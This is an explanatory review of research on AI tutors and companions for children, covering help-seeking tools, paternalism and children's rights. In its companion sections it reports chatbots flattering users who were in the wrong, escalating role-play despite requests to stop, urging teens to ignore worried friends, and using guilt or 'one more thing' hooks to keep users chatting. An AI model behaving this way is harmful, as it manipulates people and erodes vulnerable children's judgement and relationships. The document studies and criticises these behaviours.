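A tutor can also ask what kind of help a student wants. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HelpCoach* with an add-on they built for a chatbot that teaches web programming. In an earlier classroom study, they had found that university students specified both what they needed to know and what kind of help they wanted in fewer than a quarter of their questions. The students' own ratings of how specific their questions were did not match the questions.

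HelpCoach checks each question before the chatbot answers it. If a student types only "Error?", HelpCoach gives the question a low star rating and opens a template. The student picks a topic and a kind of help, such as a hint, a similar example or a check of their work. The software suggests three options for each, based on the student's code and the conversation so far. The student can skip the template. It stops appearing when the first draft of a question is specific enough, so the support fades as the student improves.

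The trial had 40 university students, half with HelpCoach and half with the ordinary chatbot. Both groups first had a short training in how to ask for help.

| Measure | With HelpCoach | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Specific first drafts, second task | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| Specific questions a week later, with HelpCoach removed | 43.7% | 32.1% (difference not significant) |
| Gain on a six-question test, same day | 1.9 | 1.2 (difference not significant) |
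| Gain on the same test, a week later | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The last result is impressive for less than an hour with the tool (p = .006), but it is based on only the 17 students from one group and 13 from the other who came back. HelpCoach also had no detectable effect on students' self-reported self-regulation, either immediately afterwards or a week later. Jin and colleagues suggest that students may not have used it for long enough. Questionnaires may also be a poor way to measure self-regulation, given how poorly students judged their own questions.

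It isn't clear why students remembered more. Students in the HelpCoach group asked better questions, but the chatbot's replies to them were no better targeted, and it often gave more help than students had asked for, so the replies probably don't explain the difference. Jin and colleagues think that putting the question into words may itself have helped, because students had to work out what they didn't understand. If so, a tutor that guesses what a child needs and provides it immediately would take away that useful work.

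Students skipped the template for only 8% of their questions, but some found it annoying when none of the options fitted. A ten-year-old would need something much simpler, such as a choice between "a clue", "an example" and "check my working", and nobody appears to have tested HelpCoach with children.

### Better help-seeking without better geometry

An earlier system, the Help Tutor, had nearly the opposite result. It tracked pupils' use of hints in a geometry program and told them when they were asking too quickly or avoiding help they needed. In 2011 Ido Roll and colleagues reported that pupils' help-seeking improved but their geometry did not. In the second of two studies, the improvement in help-seeking lasted through the month after the feedback stopped.

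One possible reason is that some of the behaviour the Help Tutor discouraged was useful. In 2008 Benjamin Shih and colleagues found signs that some pupils who went straight to the final hint then thought it through, using it as a worked example. A request for the answer looks the same whether the child goes on to study it or just copies it.

Later results are more encouraging on average. *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies, found that AI interventions had a moderate positive effect on self-regulated learning (g = 0.51), strongest while students were working on the task (0.57). This average doesn't show whether students still plan and check their work without the AI. *SRLAgent* (2025) describes a game-like AI system for teaching these skills. It warns that participants who received a lot of support may have come to depend on it, and proposes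 starting with strong guidance and reducing it later.

### Handing over control

Experts have made similar proposals about control in general. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where education and AI researchers suggested limiting an AI's role at first and widening it as learners gain skill and confidence. The suggestion is informed opinion, and they call for experiments to test it.

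Age is a reasonable starting point for deciding how much control to give a child. A nine-year-old is still learning to notice when she is stuck, so a tutor might decide when to offer help and let her choose between a clue and an example. A 16-year-old can understand why copying answers is bad for her and could set most of the rules herself, though the adult chess players understood this too and many still kept pressing the button.

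A better test of whether a child should decide when help comes is how she does after getting more control. If she asks for help when she is stuck and then solves the next problem alone, the tutor can leave more of the timing to her. If she starts asking on every problem and can't do similar ones alone a few days later, the tutor can show her a record of this and suggest a stricter rule for the next week. The record would give her evidence about how she uses help, which is hard to get from a single evening's homework.

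## How AI companions influence children's feelings, choices and relationships

A child gets less practice at fractions when a tutor helps too much. An AI companion can likewise leave her with less practice at calming down, judging whether she was unfair to a friend, or stopping when she has decided to stop. It can also give her practice that she would get nowhere else. Its effect depends largely on particular features of the software, and researchers have measured some of these far better than others. Most of this research has been on adults, so the results may overstate or understate the effect on a 13-year-old.

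### Who leads the conversation

A companion can raise a subject itself, or push one further than the user was taking it. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked parents and experts in developmental psychology what they thought of this. The researchers picked eight excerpts, covering romance, emotional support and storytelling, from 253 chat logs donated by eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. In 26 interviews, including five pilots, American parents and experts read some of the excerpts and commented on them.

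Twelve interviewees thought that romantic role-play could be acceptable for some teenagers, like a teen romance novel. Six thought it was never acceptable for anyone under 18. The interviewees saw more risk when the AI started, escalated or dominated an interaction beyond what the young person had intended. A crush storyline that a 15-year-old begins herself would worry them less than a light-hearted chat that the software turns physical. One interviewee noticed that a character had described the teenage user's face turning red. This is a kind of taking over, because the software supplies a feeling that the teenager could have worked out for herself.

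Parents tended to flag single events, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious line, while experts looked for patterns, such as the same distress coming up week after week. A filter that checks one message at a time suits the parents' approach but would miss a slow escalation in which no single message looks bad.

These are adults' opinions about excerpts, so they can't show how the conversations affected the young people in them. Users' own reports give some support to the worry about who leads. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. One user's character, set up as a parent figure, kept making the relationship sexual. Another user told a character to stop, and it replied that it would continue. Some users rewrote the character's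 messages to restore the role they had asked for. Teenagers who came for comfort then have to fend off advances, and a character that ignores "stop" gives them a poor model of consent.

The posts are useful evidence that this can happen, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers searched for words related to attachment, distress and overuse, and people with nothing to complain about post less. Nobody verified the users' ages either.

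### When the AI takes the user's side

The best experiments on any of these features concern sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer ones may agree with users less.

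The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right, after a flattering AI | Willingness to repair the relationship |
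|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat was the most realistic experiment and had the smallest effects. On seven-point scales, the flattering AI raised people's belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. These are still notable changes for one short conversation about a real event. People who wrote to the other person after reading a flattering reply also apologised or admitted fault less often (50%, compared with 75% after a critical reply). But Cheng and colleagues measured what people wrote and intended during the study, not whether anyone later made up with a friend.

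The experiments also had no neutral condition, so it is unclear whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. The researchers say they left out a neutral reply because people often read one as approval. Developers face the same problem, because a teenager may think a chatbot that avoids taking sides agrees with her.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A companion probably does most to replace a child's judgement when it leaves this out. The boy whose friend did not invite him to a birthday party can easily see his own side. He needs practice at imagining his friend's side, for example that the friend's mother allowed only four guests. A companion that tells him "you deserve better" lets him skip that practice.

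A child would be unlikely to notice the problem with a flattering AI. In experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more, rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again. When they were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. Changing the tone from warm to neutral didn't reduce the influence either. An "I am an AI" label may be worth having for other reasons, but it probably won't protect a child from flattery.

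Nobody has repeated these experiments with minors, and the effect could be larger or smaller for them. In a survey that the Youth AI Safety Institute cites, 13- and 14-year-olds trusted companions' advice more than 15- to 17-year-olds did. But unlike some adults who live alone, most teenagers have parents, siblings and classmates who contradict them daily. The institute's testers also found that companions readily supported decisions such as dropping out of school, and told users to ignore friends who were worried about how much they used the app. Telling teenagers to ignore their friends is more harmful than ordinary flattery because it discourages them from listening to the people most likely to correct the companion's advice.

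### "I care, and I'm always here"

Companions often write as if they had feelings. The best evidence on how this affects minors is *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a study of 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each child read two conversations in which a chatbot helps a pupil whose group has ignored her ideas for a project. In one, the chatbot says that it cares, is proud of her and will always be there. In the other, it is kind but says that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talks about what helps most students.

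Of the 253 children who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the first chatbot, 13.8% preferred the second and 19.4% liked them equally. The children also felt emotionally closer to the first (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it somewhat more. Parents were less keen on it, though 53.4% still chose it for their child.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = .082). That conclusion is doubtful because the average ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a bigger gap than the one for trust, which the researchers did count as real. A chatbot that says it has no feelings may therefore be less useful to children as well as less appealing.

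Children who preferred the caring chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents rated their family relationships as weaker. This fits the idea that companions appeal most to children who lack support. But their average anxiety was close to normal for their age, at 51.3 on a scale where 50 is typical. The few who preferred the plainer chatbot were less anxious than is typical, averaging 44.9.

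The children read the conversations instead of chatting with either bot, so the study measures first impressions. It also can't separate the effect of warmth from that of claimed feelings, because the caring chatbot was warm and also claimed to have feelings. A chatbot can warmly say "That must have hurt" without claiming to feel anything, whereas "I hate that happened to you" does claim a feeling. If a third version that was warm but made no such claims did as well, developers could drop the claims without the child losing anything.

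A companion's claims of need may matter more than its claims of affection, because they make the child feel responsible for it. A girl who believes that her companion is lonely may start looking after its feelings when she needs to attend to her own. One of the Reddit users felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. Namvarpour and colleagues found other accounts of guilt and grief from users who understood that they were talking to software, so explaining this to a teenager may not be enough to prevent these feelings.

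### Memory and messages nobody asked for

A companion can comfort a child better if it remembers what the child has told it. A boy whose grandmother has died would find it miserable to explain this again every evening. But software can remember different kinds of things. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built from similar parts. The assistants mostly used memory to keep track of tasks, while the companions more often stored the model's own conclusions about the user and the relationship.

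An assistant might record that a girl has a chemistry test on Friday, while a companion might record a guess, such as that she is afraid of disappointing her father. If she can't see the guess, she can't correct it, and the companion may treat it as fact in later replies and keep bringing it up until she starts to believe it. This would influence how she understands herself, which is a large part of what teenagers are trying to work out. The risk is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

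A shared history also makes a companion harder to replace. After an update, some Reddit users wanted a familiar character back, including its emojis and excited punctuation. One user had a panic attack when they found the site was unavailable. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether they remembered an event from ordinary life or from a chat.

Some of the systems that Feng and colleagues studied can also message users first. A timer starts the model while the user is away, and the model may add to its notes, write a diary entry about its own afternoon, or send the user a message. Assistants typically message first because of a task, whereas companions more often do so for the sake of the relationship. If the user has asked for no more messages, some systems block them in code. Others only add the request to the model's instructions, which the model may not follow.

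An unprompted message from an AI companion can take a small decision away from a child. A boy who is bored and slightly sad after school has to work out what he wants and perhaps whom to call. If his companion texts "I was thinking about you", he doesn't have to do either. The message may also cheer him up. A friend who texts when she has time would interrupt him in the same way, but a company can time its companion's messages to bring back as many users as possible.

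Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions. The women knew how the timers worked, often because they had set them up themselves, yet they still felt that the companion had chosen to write. The interviews are not direct evidence about children, but a 12-year-old would probably be no better at resisting this impression than someone who had set up the timer herself.

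### Getting away from the conversation

Adults often end chats with companions by saying goodbye, which gives the app a chance to pressure them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user in 1,200 short conversations with six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or some other pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

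The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, whose average age was 42. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
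| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user had left a question unanswered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as up to 14 times more engagement. That is fair for the number of messages, but the largest increase in time spent was about sixfold, or 82 seconds. People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, and some because the pushier replies made them angry enough to answer back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Of the people who continued the conversation, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

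An extra minute does an adult little harm, but a child who says she is going to bed is regulating herself, and the reply pressures her to change her mind just as she acts on her decision. The tactic also exploits the good manners her parents have spent years teaching her. Guilt didn't explain the adults' behaviour, perhaps because they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt may matter more to a teenager who has talked to the same character for months. Some of the Reddit users described characters that acted upset when users said they would be away.

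Companies have some commercial reason to avoid the crudest replies. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. The "one more thing" hook provoked much less anger and kept people longest. So if companies drop only the tactics that annoy users, they may keep the most effective one.

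### Do companions make people lonely?

Heavy users of AI companions tend to be lonelier than other people. Companions may be taking the place of friends, or people with few friends may be looking for companions, and researchers can't tell which from a single survey.

An experiment can show whether chatbots cause changes in people's feelings and relationships if it randomly assigns who uses one and how much. The largest experiment, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), randomly assigned how people used a chatbot, but not how much. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports that 981 adults, average age 40, used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally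 dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their levels at the start.

The experiment's random assignment doesn't show that longer chatbot use made people lonelier, because the researchers didn't assign how long people used it. A bad month may make someone both chat for longer and feel lonelier. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues reported some benefits from voice in the first version of the paper, but in the abstract they have since posted at MIT, they report that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect.

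*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. Overall, the companion had no significant effect on people's social lives. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is good evidence that ordinary adults don't quickly become dependent on a companion assigned by a researcher, but weaker evidence about lonely teenagers who seek one out themselves.

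Longer studies follow people who use chatbots by choice. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When people felt less socially connected, they later used chatbots more for company. More chatbot use also predicted more loneliness later on a single question about emotional isolation, but not a significant fall on the broader and more stable measure of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

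*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. The 439 who answered both times were 29 years old on average. How much they used companions at the start had no direct link with their well-being a year later. Those who were still heavy users a year later saw people in person less and felt somewhat worse. The researchers suggest that companions displaced human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so some users may have turned to the app after losing touch with friends. The link through reduced in-person contact was also very small, with one standard deviation more use associated with only about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being.

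The most relevant study of minors covers AI in general, not just companions. In 2024, Shunsen Huang and colleagues reported surveying 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice; their average age was 13. Mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later mental health problems. Motives for using AI, including escape and social contact, linked mental health problems to later dependence. Like the results for adults, this is better evidence that unhappy people turn to AI than that AI makes them unhappy.

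A teenager can become dependent on a companion without becoming lonelier, and that dependence can do harm in other ways. Some of the Reddit users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. An average effect near zero could include harm to a small minority and modest help to others, and a trial of 183 adults would probably miss this difference. Research should focus on people with the fewest alternatives. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, though this too could be because people in distress seek more support.

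### What young people get from companions

Companions seem to comfort people for a while. In the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a companion relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred after each session over a week. This is compatible with the longer studies, because people can feel better after each session without feeling better over the year.

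Comfort may also make it easier to say something for the first time. One Reddit user found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it to someone directly. Another found it less awkward to try out different pronouns in a chat than with a person, and learned something from how it felt. The experts and parents Yu and colleagues interviewed also saw value in an "interactive diary" that could help a teenager find words for a feeling, and in a place to talk about sexuality for those who risked bullying if they did so at school.

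Users can also rehearse conversations with a companion. One user practised romantic conversations with an AI and then had the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. This looks a lot like scaffolding, because the practice helped the user do something without the AI. The practice would have been less useful if it had replaced the real conversation. Some interviewees thought it might also teach the wrong lessons, because a partner that always responds perfectly gives no practice at handling an argument. A developer could fairly easily build a rehearsal partner that sometimes says no or misunderstands, which would be less pleasant but much more realistic.

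Access to AI companions matters most to teenagers who have nobody suitable to talk to. A parent may be asleep, or be the problem, and a counsellor may have a waiting list. One argument against simply banning companions for minors is therefore that a ban would leave lonely children with the same need for connection that led them to the product. One young user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health but was now off limits because of their age. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing the comfort and creative play as well.

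The need will remain, as the argument says, but a companion may not meet it. It could dull the need without meeting it, leaving a child less inclined to look for something that would. In a trial with first-year university students, texting with a stranger eased loneliness better than a chatbot did, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot did improve bad moods. The researchers suggest that the students gained from being able to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot doesn't need support.

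If that is right, taking away a companion could help a teenager who then turns to classmates, but hurt one who has nobody to turn to. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in late 2025. A study of what those users did next could show how many fall into each group, but none seems to have been published. Until then, it would be sensible to give users notice and help them find other support before cutting them off. Most teenagers would probably manage, since 80% of companion users in the survey that the Youth AI Safety Institute cites still spent more time with real friends than with their companions.

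### Helping a teenager decide

A companion's advice can replace a teenager's judgement even when the advice is good. The experts Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to avoid telling young people what to do in sensitive situations and to ask about their goals and feelings. One said that answering with a flat "yes, you should" can mean overlooking important background.

Questions alone have the same weakness here as in maths. A boy who asks whether to drop his friend may have thought only of ending the friendship or pretending not to care, and asking how he feels won't show him what else he could do. A companion could instead use *emotional coaching*, which means helping someone to recognise a feeling and see what they could do about it. It might reply: "That sounds like it hurt. Do you know why he didn't invite you, or are you guessing? You could ask him, see how he is on Monday, or spend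 more time with other people for a while. You could also end the friendship, as you said. How would you like things to be a month from now?"

This reply suggests a word for the feeling but lets him reject it, separates what he knows from what he assumes, and adds options he may not have considered. It keeps his own option on the list. Leaving it out would steer him while appearing to offer a choice, as when a parent asks "English or maths?" and the child wanted to discuss whether to do homework at all. The last question asks him to use his own values, which makes the decision his. If he then wants the companion's opinion, it can give one with a reason and mention what it doesn't know about the other boy.

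Coaching takes longer than advice, and a child may like it less. People in the sycophancy experiments preferred the AI that took their side, and most of the children in Kim's study preferred the one that said it cared. A developer who chooses replies based on what users like would therefore tend to choose against coaching. A better measure would be whether, after a few coaching conversations, the child can list his options in the next quarrel before opening the app.

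Some situations call for direct instructions. A teenager who says she plans to hurt herself needs to hear plainly whom to contact now, and giving her a list of options would be dangerous. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite tests in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to support in only 10%. Their own review of 100 studies of young people and AI found that researchers had proposed many safeguards but built few and tested even fewer.

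## Who may decide for a child, and on what grounds

A tutor that withholds an answer for a child's own good is practising *paternalism*, which is interfering with someone's choice, without their agreement, to benefit them. Many adults would resent this from software they had paid for, but want it for their children. *Paternalism towards Children* (Grill, 2018) observes that writers on paternalism sometimes presume without argument that it is justified towards children. That missing argument matters because the grounds for deciding on a child's behalf also limit who may do it and how far they may go.

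### Bad choices and unfinished choosers

The standard argument for letting adults decide for children is that children often misjudge the consequences of a choice and that their values are still forming. A nine-year-old who wants to give up reading can't picture needing it at 30. An eleven-year-old who is certain he will be a professional gamer may change his mind by the end of the summer, so an adult who overrules him seems to override fewer settled values than someone who overrules a grown man's choice of career.

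The philosopher Tamar Schapiro built on this point about values in "What Is a Child?" (1999) and revised her view in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), which separates two arguments that people often treat as one. The *proficiency argument* is that adults may decide for children because children choose badly. The *attributability argument* is that adults may do so because children can't yet make choices that are fully their own, good or bad.

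She thinks the proficiency argument is too weak on its own, because adults also choose badly and are still allowed to refuse life-saving treatment. Howard Cohen, who argued in 1980 for equal rights for children, said that a child who chooses badly needs an adviser whose help can be turned down, just as an adult with a complicated tax return does. Finding every child an adviser sounded impractical in 1980, but a chatbot could now do part of the job, which makes Cohen's objection harder to dismiss.

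Schapiro, drawing on Kant, argues that a small child has strong impulses but no settled point of view from which to accept or reject them, so an adult who stops her is not overruling a decision that is fully hers. A father may let his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but insist on warm ones if necessary. His wife could rightly object to the same treatment, because he would be treating her like a child.

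Schapiro argues that adults have to earn the authority to decide for a child by protecting her interests, including her interest in learning to govern herself, and that they should give principled reasons for their restrictions as far as possible. A tutor that limits hints so that a girl can soon do fractions alone might meet these conditions. A companion that makes her feel guilty about going to bed does not, because it restrains her for the company's benefit.

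Critics reply that Schapiro's criterion for adulthood doesn't separate children from adults. PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, points out in *What Is a Child?*, its commentary on the 1999 article, that some people under 17 have a settled character and some over 21 do not. A 15-year-old may save carefully for a bicycle while her uncle gambles away his rent, yet the law lets only the uncle run his own affairs. In a 20-year study of moral reasoning by Anne Colby, Lawrence Kohlberg and colleagues, fewer than 10% of participants ever reasoned from principles that went beyond their society's rules. Requiring adults to live by principles they have worked out for themselves would therefore exclude most adults, while requiring only that they give reasons would include most primary-school children.

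Schapiro can reply that she is defending a general practice, and that adults may still look at proficiency when they decide, say, who is ready to drive. But that leaves age as a rough proxy for ability. Lawmakers need such proxies because they can't assess every child. A maths tutor has less reason to rely on age, since it can observe what a particular girl does when given more control. A companion has no comparable test of whether a 15-year-old can cope with a break-up, so age should count for more in setting its limits than in setting a tutor's.

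### The right to an open future

Parents also make choices that their children will have to live with as adults. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a *right to an open future*. A toddler can't yet use some adult rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, but other people can already violate them. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust". His example was a two-month-old baby's right to walk down a public pavement. Cutting off the baby's legs would violate that right before the baby could use it.

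A child's right to an open future forbids closing off important options before the child can decide about them. Feinberg thought that education should send a child into adult life with "as many open opportunities as possible". The usual test case is Wisconsin v. Yoder, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) presents it as a case of a 15-year-old who had no say over her education.

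No upbringing can keep every option open. A child who spends her afternoons on the violin can't spend them on gymnastics, and a parent who offers a little of everything takes away the chance to start one thing early and stick to it. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) gives the example of a church that only admits people baptised as infants. A father who declines the baptism shuts his daughter out of that church for life, but hardly anyone would say he had violated her rights. The same goes for a mother who takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons.

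A more modest version of the right to an open future would require only a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that plausible, but points out that Feinberg's argument gives no way to decide which options belong in the range. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that the child's interests and her other, less disputed rights already cover everything useful in the idea. Feinberg's phrase is still a helpful reminder to ask which options a habit will close off. Whether or not it violates a right, copying her maths for three years will make it hard for a pupil to become an engineer.

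### Wanting the answer now and the method later

A child's *present autonomy* is the autonomy she has now, and her *future autonomy* is that of the adult she will become. The two can conflict, and it isn't obvious that future autonomy should take priority. Millum argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If someone agrees today to lend a pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow.

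Suppose a fourteen-year-old has ten problems on simultaneous equations due in the morning. She asks her tutor for the answers at half past nine the night before. At eighteen she will want to study engineering and will wish she had learned the method.

A student's request that an AI tutor do her homework deserves some weight, because she may be tired or have a history essay that matters more to her. But a tutor that declines restricts her less than a parent who locks up her phone, because she can still work out the answers, hand the sheet in unfinished or ask someone else.

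The wish she will have at eighteen can't settle the matter. The tutor doesn't know that she will choose engineering, and plenty of adults wish they had practised the piano more. If every likely regret justified overruling her, she would have little free time. It makes more sense to ask how much the choice would harm her and whether she can make up for it later. Skipping one worksheet does very little harm, but copying every week for two years does a lot, because later maths depends on this method.

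Tonight the tutor could solve one similar problem in full, help her with the first on the sheet, and suggest that she hand in what she has done with a note to her teacher. If it filled in the other nine, her teacher would wrongly conclude that she was ready to move on, which is a reason not to do so that has nothing to do with paternalism. If she would rather stop and go to bed, that is her decision.

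If the same thing happens every week, the tutor should raise it at a better time, such as Sunday afternoon. She may then say that she wants to pass algebra and would like the tutor to be stricter on weeknights. A rule she has agreed to serves her interests at eighteen without overruling her at fourteen. If she understands what she stands to lose and still refuses, adults have a case for insisting on the practice, since she can't easily make up two lost years of maths. That decision belongs to her parents and teachers, who know what else is going on in her life.

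### What the Convention says

The most widely accepted statement of what adults owe children is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). Most countries have ratified it, though the United States has not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes. Three of its articles divide up the authority to decide:

- Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official actions concerning children. The word "a" matters, because it leaves room for other considerations.
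- Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her. Adults must give those views due weight for her age and maturity, but don't have to follow them.
- Article 5 protects parents' right and duty to guide the child, in a manner consistent with her "evolving capacities". The guidance concerns how she exercises her own rights, so parents should hand over more of the decisions as she becomes able to make them.

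The Convention binds states and predates the web. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees it, consulted 709 children in 28 countries before explaining how it applies online in *General comment No. 25* (2021). The comment is guidance, so it has less legal force than the treaty. It calls on states to make children's best interests a primary consideration in both the design and regulation of digital services, and to ensure that companies fit services to children's evolving capacities. It also calls for filters that block harmful material without otherwise restricting information, and for the reasons behind such limits to be explained to children in language they can understand.

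The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that states should ensure that automated systems "are not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". The passage is about manipulation and software that infers a child's inner state, so the sensible reading is that it forbids influence that bypasses the child's judgement. Read literally, it goes too far, because it would also rule out a tutor that encourages a child to try again. The narrower reading would still count against a companion that detects a child's loneliness and uses it to prolong a chat.

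These principles leave a lot open. "Best interests" can justify nearly anything an adult already wants to do, and nobody has a scale for measuring evolving capacities. Governments have also been slow to act on the guidance. The 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (March 2026) was still urging them to protect everyone under 18 across digital spaces, and said that political will was missing.

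### Whose authority an AI acts on

An AI system has no authority of its own over a child. It can only act on somebody else's, and at least five parties have a claim:

| Who | Basis of the claim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Child | It is her life, and she has rights to information, privacy and freedom of thought | Serious danger, or lasting costs she can't yet judge |
| Parent | Primary responsibility for her upbringing, and knowledge of her | Shrinks as she matures, and fails if the parent is the danger |
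| School | Responsibility for her education and for her safety in its care | Covers little of her private life |
| Company | Responsibility for what its product does | Gives no right to decide how she should live |
| State | Duty to protect children and set common rules | Knows little about any one child |

In practice the company has the most control, because it trains the model and decides which settings parents and schools can change. This technical control doesn't give it the best moral claim to decide for a child. It can rightly refuse to offer something harmful, but it needs a better reason than its own preferences to steer a child's beliefs.

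How much say parents should have depends on the question. Suppose a 15-year-old from a devout family asks a chatbot whether God exists and whether she has to keep going to church. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives her freedom of thought and religion, and gives her parents the right to guide her in using it, in a way that fits her evolving capacities. They may teach her their faith and ask her to come to church, but they have a much weaker claim to software that hides what other people believe. The chatbot should explain the main arguments, including her parents' side, without pushing her toward or away from their faith. A church school could reasonably have its tutor teach doctrine in a religion lesson, as long as the tutor presents it as the church's teaching.

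Millum discusses a child of atheists who wants to attend a church meeting. The philosopher Mianna Lotz argues that the parents should not stop the child, because the child has a right to an open future. Millum replies that the child's wish deserves some respect now, whatever its effect on the child's future. His explanation is simpler, and it applies just as well to a question a child types into a chatbot.

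When a 14-year-old boy asks how he would know whether he is gay, or how contraception works, his own claim to an answer is even stronger. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that children should have confidential access to trustworthy health information, and reports that adolescents especially wanted this for sexual health. His parents may tell him what they think about sex, but he needs accurate information whatever they think. Telling them that he asked could also expose him to rejection, and nobody can take the disclosure back. This does not give him a claim to sexual role-play, which a company can refuse and a state can forbid without keeping any information from him.

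Family conflict is different because the parents are one side of the dispute. A 16-year-old who says her father took her phone for no reason may be leaving out that he warned her three times. If a chatbot sides with her, it undermines a parent it has never heard from, but reciting "your parents know best" doesn't help her either. It can ask what her father would say, help her plan a calm conversation, and leave the decision about the phone to him. If she describes being hit, the state's duty to protect her overrides her father's claim to decide for her. The chatbot should then direct her to a helpline or another adult she trusts rather than automatically message her father, which could put her in danger.

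### What parents know, and how they know it

Parents who have authority over a child may want to see what she tells an AI, and there appears to be a strong case that this would protect her. For decades, studies found that teenagers whose parents knew more about their friends and whereabouts got into less trouble, and Racz and McMahon (2011) describe poor monitoring as a widely recognised risk factor for conduct problems. In a small trial by Thomas Dishion and colleagues (2003), a programme for families of high-risk young teenagers helped parents to keep up their monitoring, and the teenagers used fewer drugs. But the programme covered family life more broadly, and the trial didn't test secretly reading messages.

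Most earlier studies of parental monitoring measured what parents knew but not how they knew it. *Parental Monitoring* (Stattin and Kerr, 2000) separated the possible sources of this knowledge in a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. A mother may know that her son was at the skate park because he told her, because she asked, or because he needed her permission to go. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them, and this source was also the one most closely linked to less delinquency.

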